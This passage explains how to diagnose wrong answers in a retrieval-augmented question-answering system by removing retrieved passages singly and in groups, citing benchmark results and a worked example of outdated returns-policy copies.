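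Removing passages one at a time can miss the cause. Across 51 questions for which the search had found two supporting passages, removing either one lowered the F1 score by about 0.2 on average, while removing both lowered it by 0.49. For seven of these questions, removing both passages lowered the score even though removing either one alone did not.

The same could happen with misleading passages. Suppose the shop's new retriever fetches the current returns policy and three copies of the old one, and the system starts answering "30 days". Removing one old copy may change nothing, because two others remain. The operator should first rerun the query with the saved passages to confirm that the error repeats, then remove passages one at a time, and then remove all the passages that make the same claim at once. If the answer changes to "60 days" when all three copies are gone, the old policy is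 the likely cause, and deleting only one copy from the index would not have fixed the error.

Jain and Vedam tested the method on benchmark questions, mostly by removing passages that supported the right answer. Their results show that it can find what a good answer depends on. Whether it finds misleading passages as reliably after an alarm in a live system is still untested.
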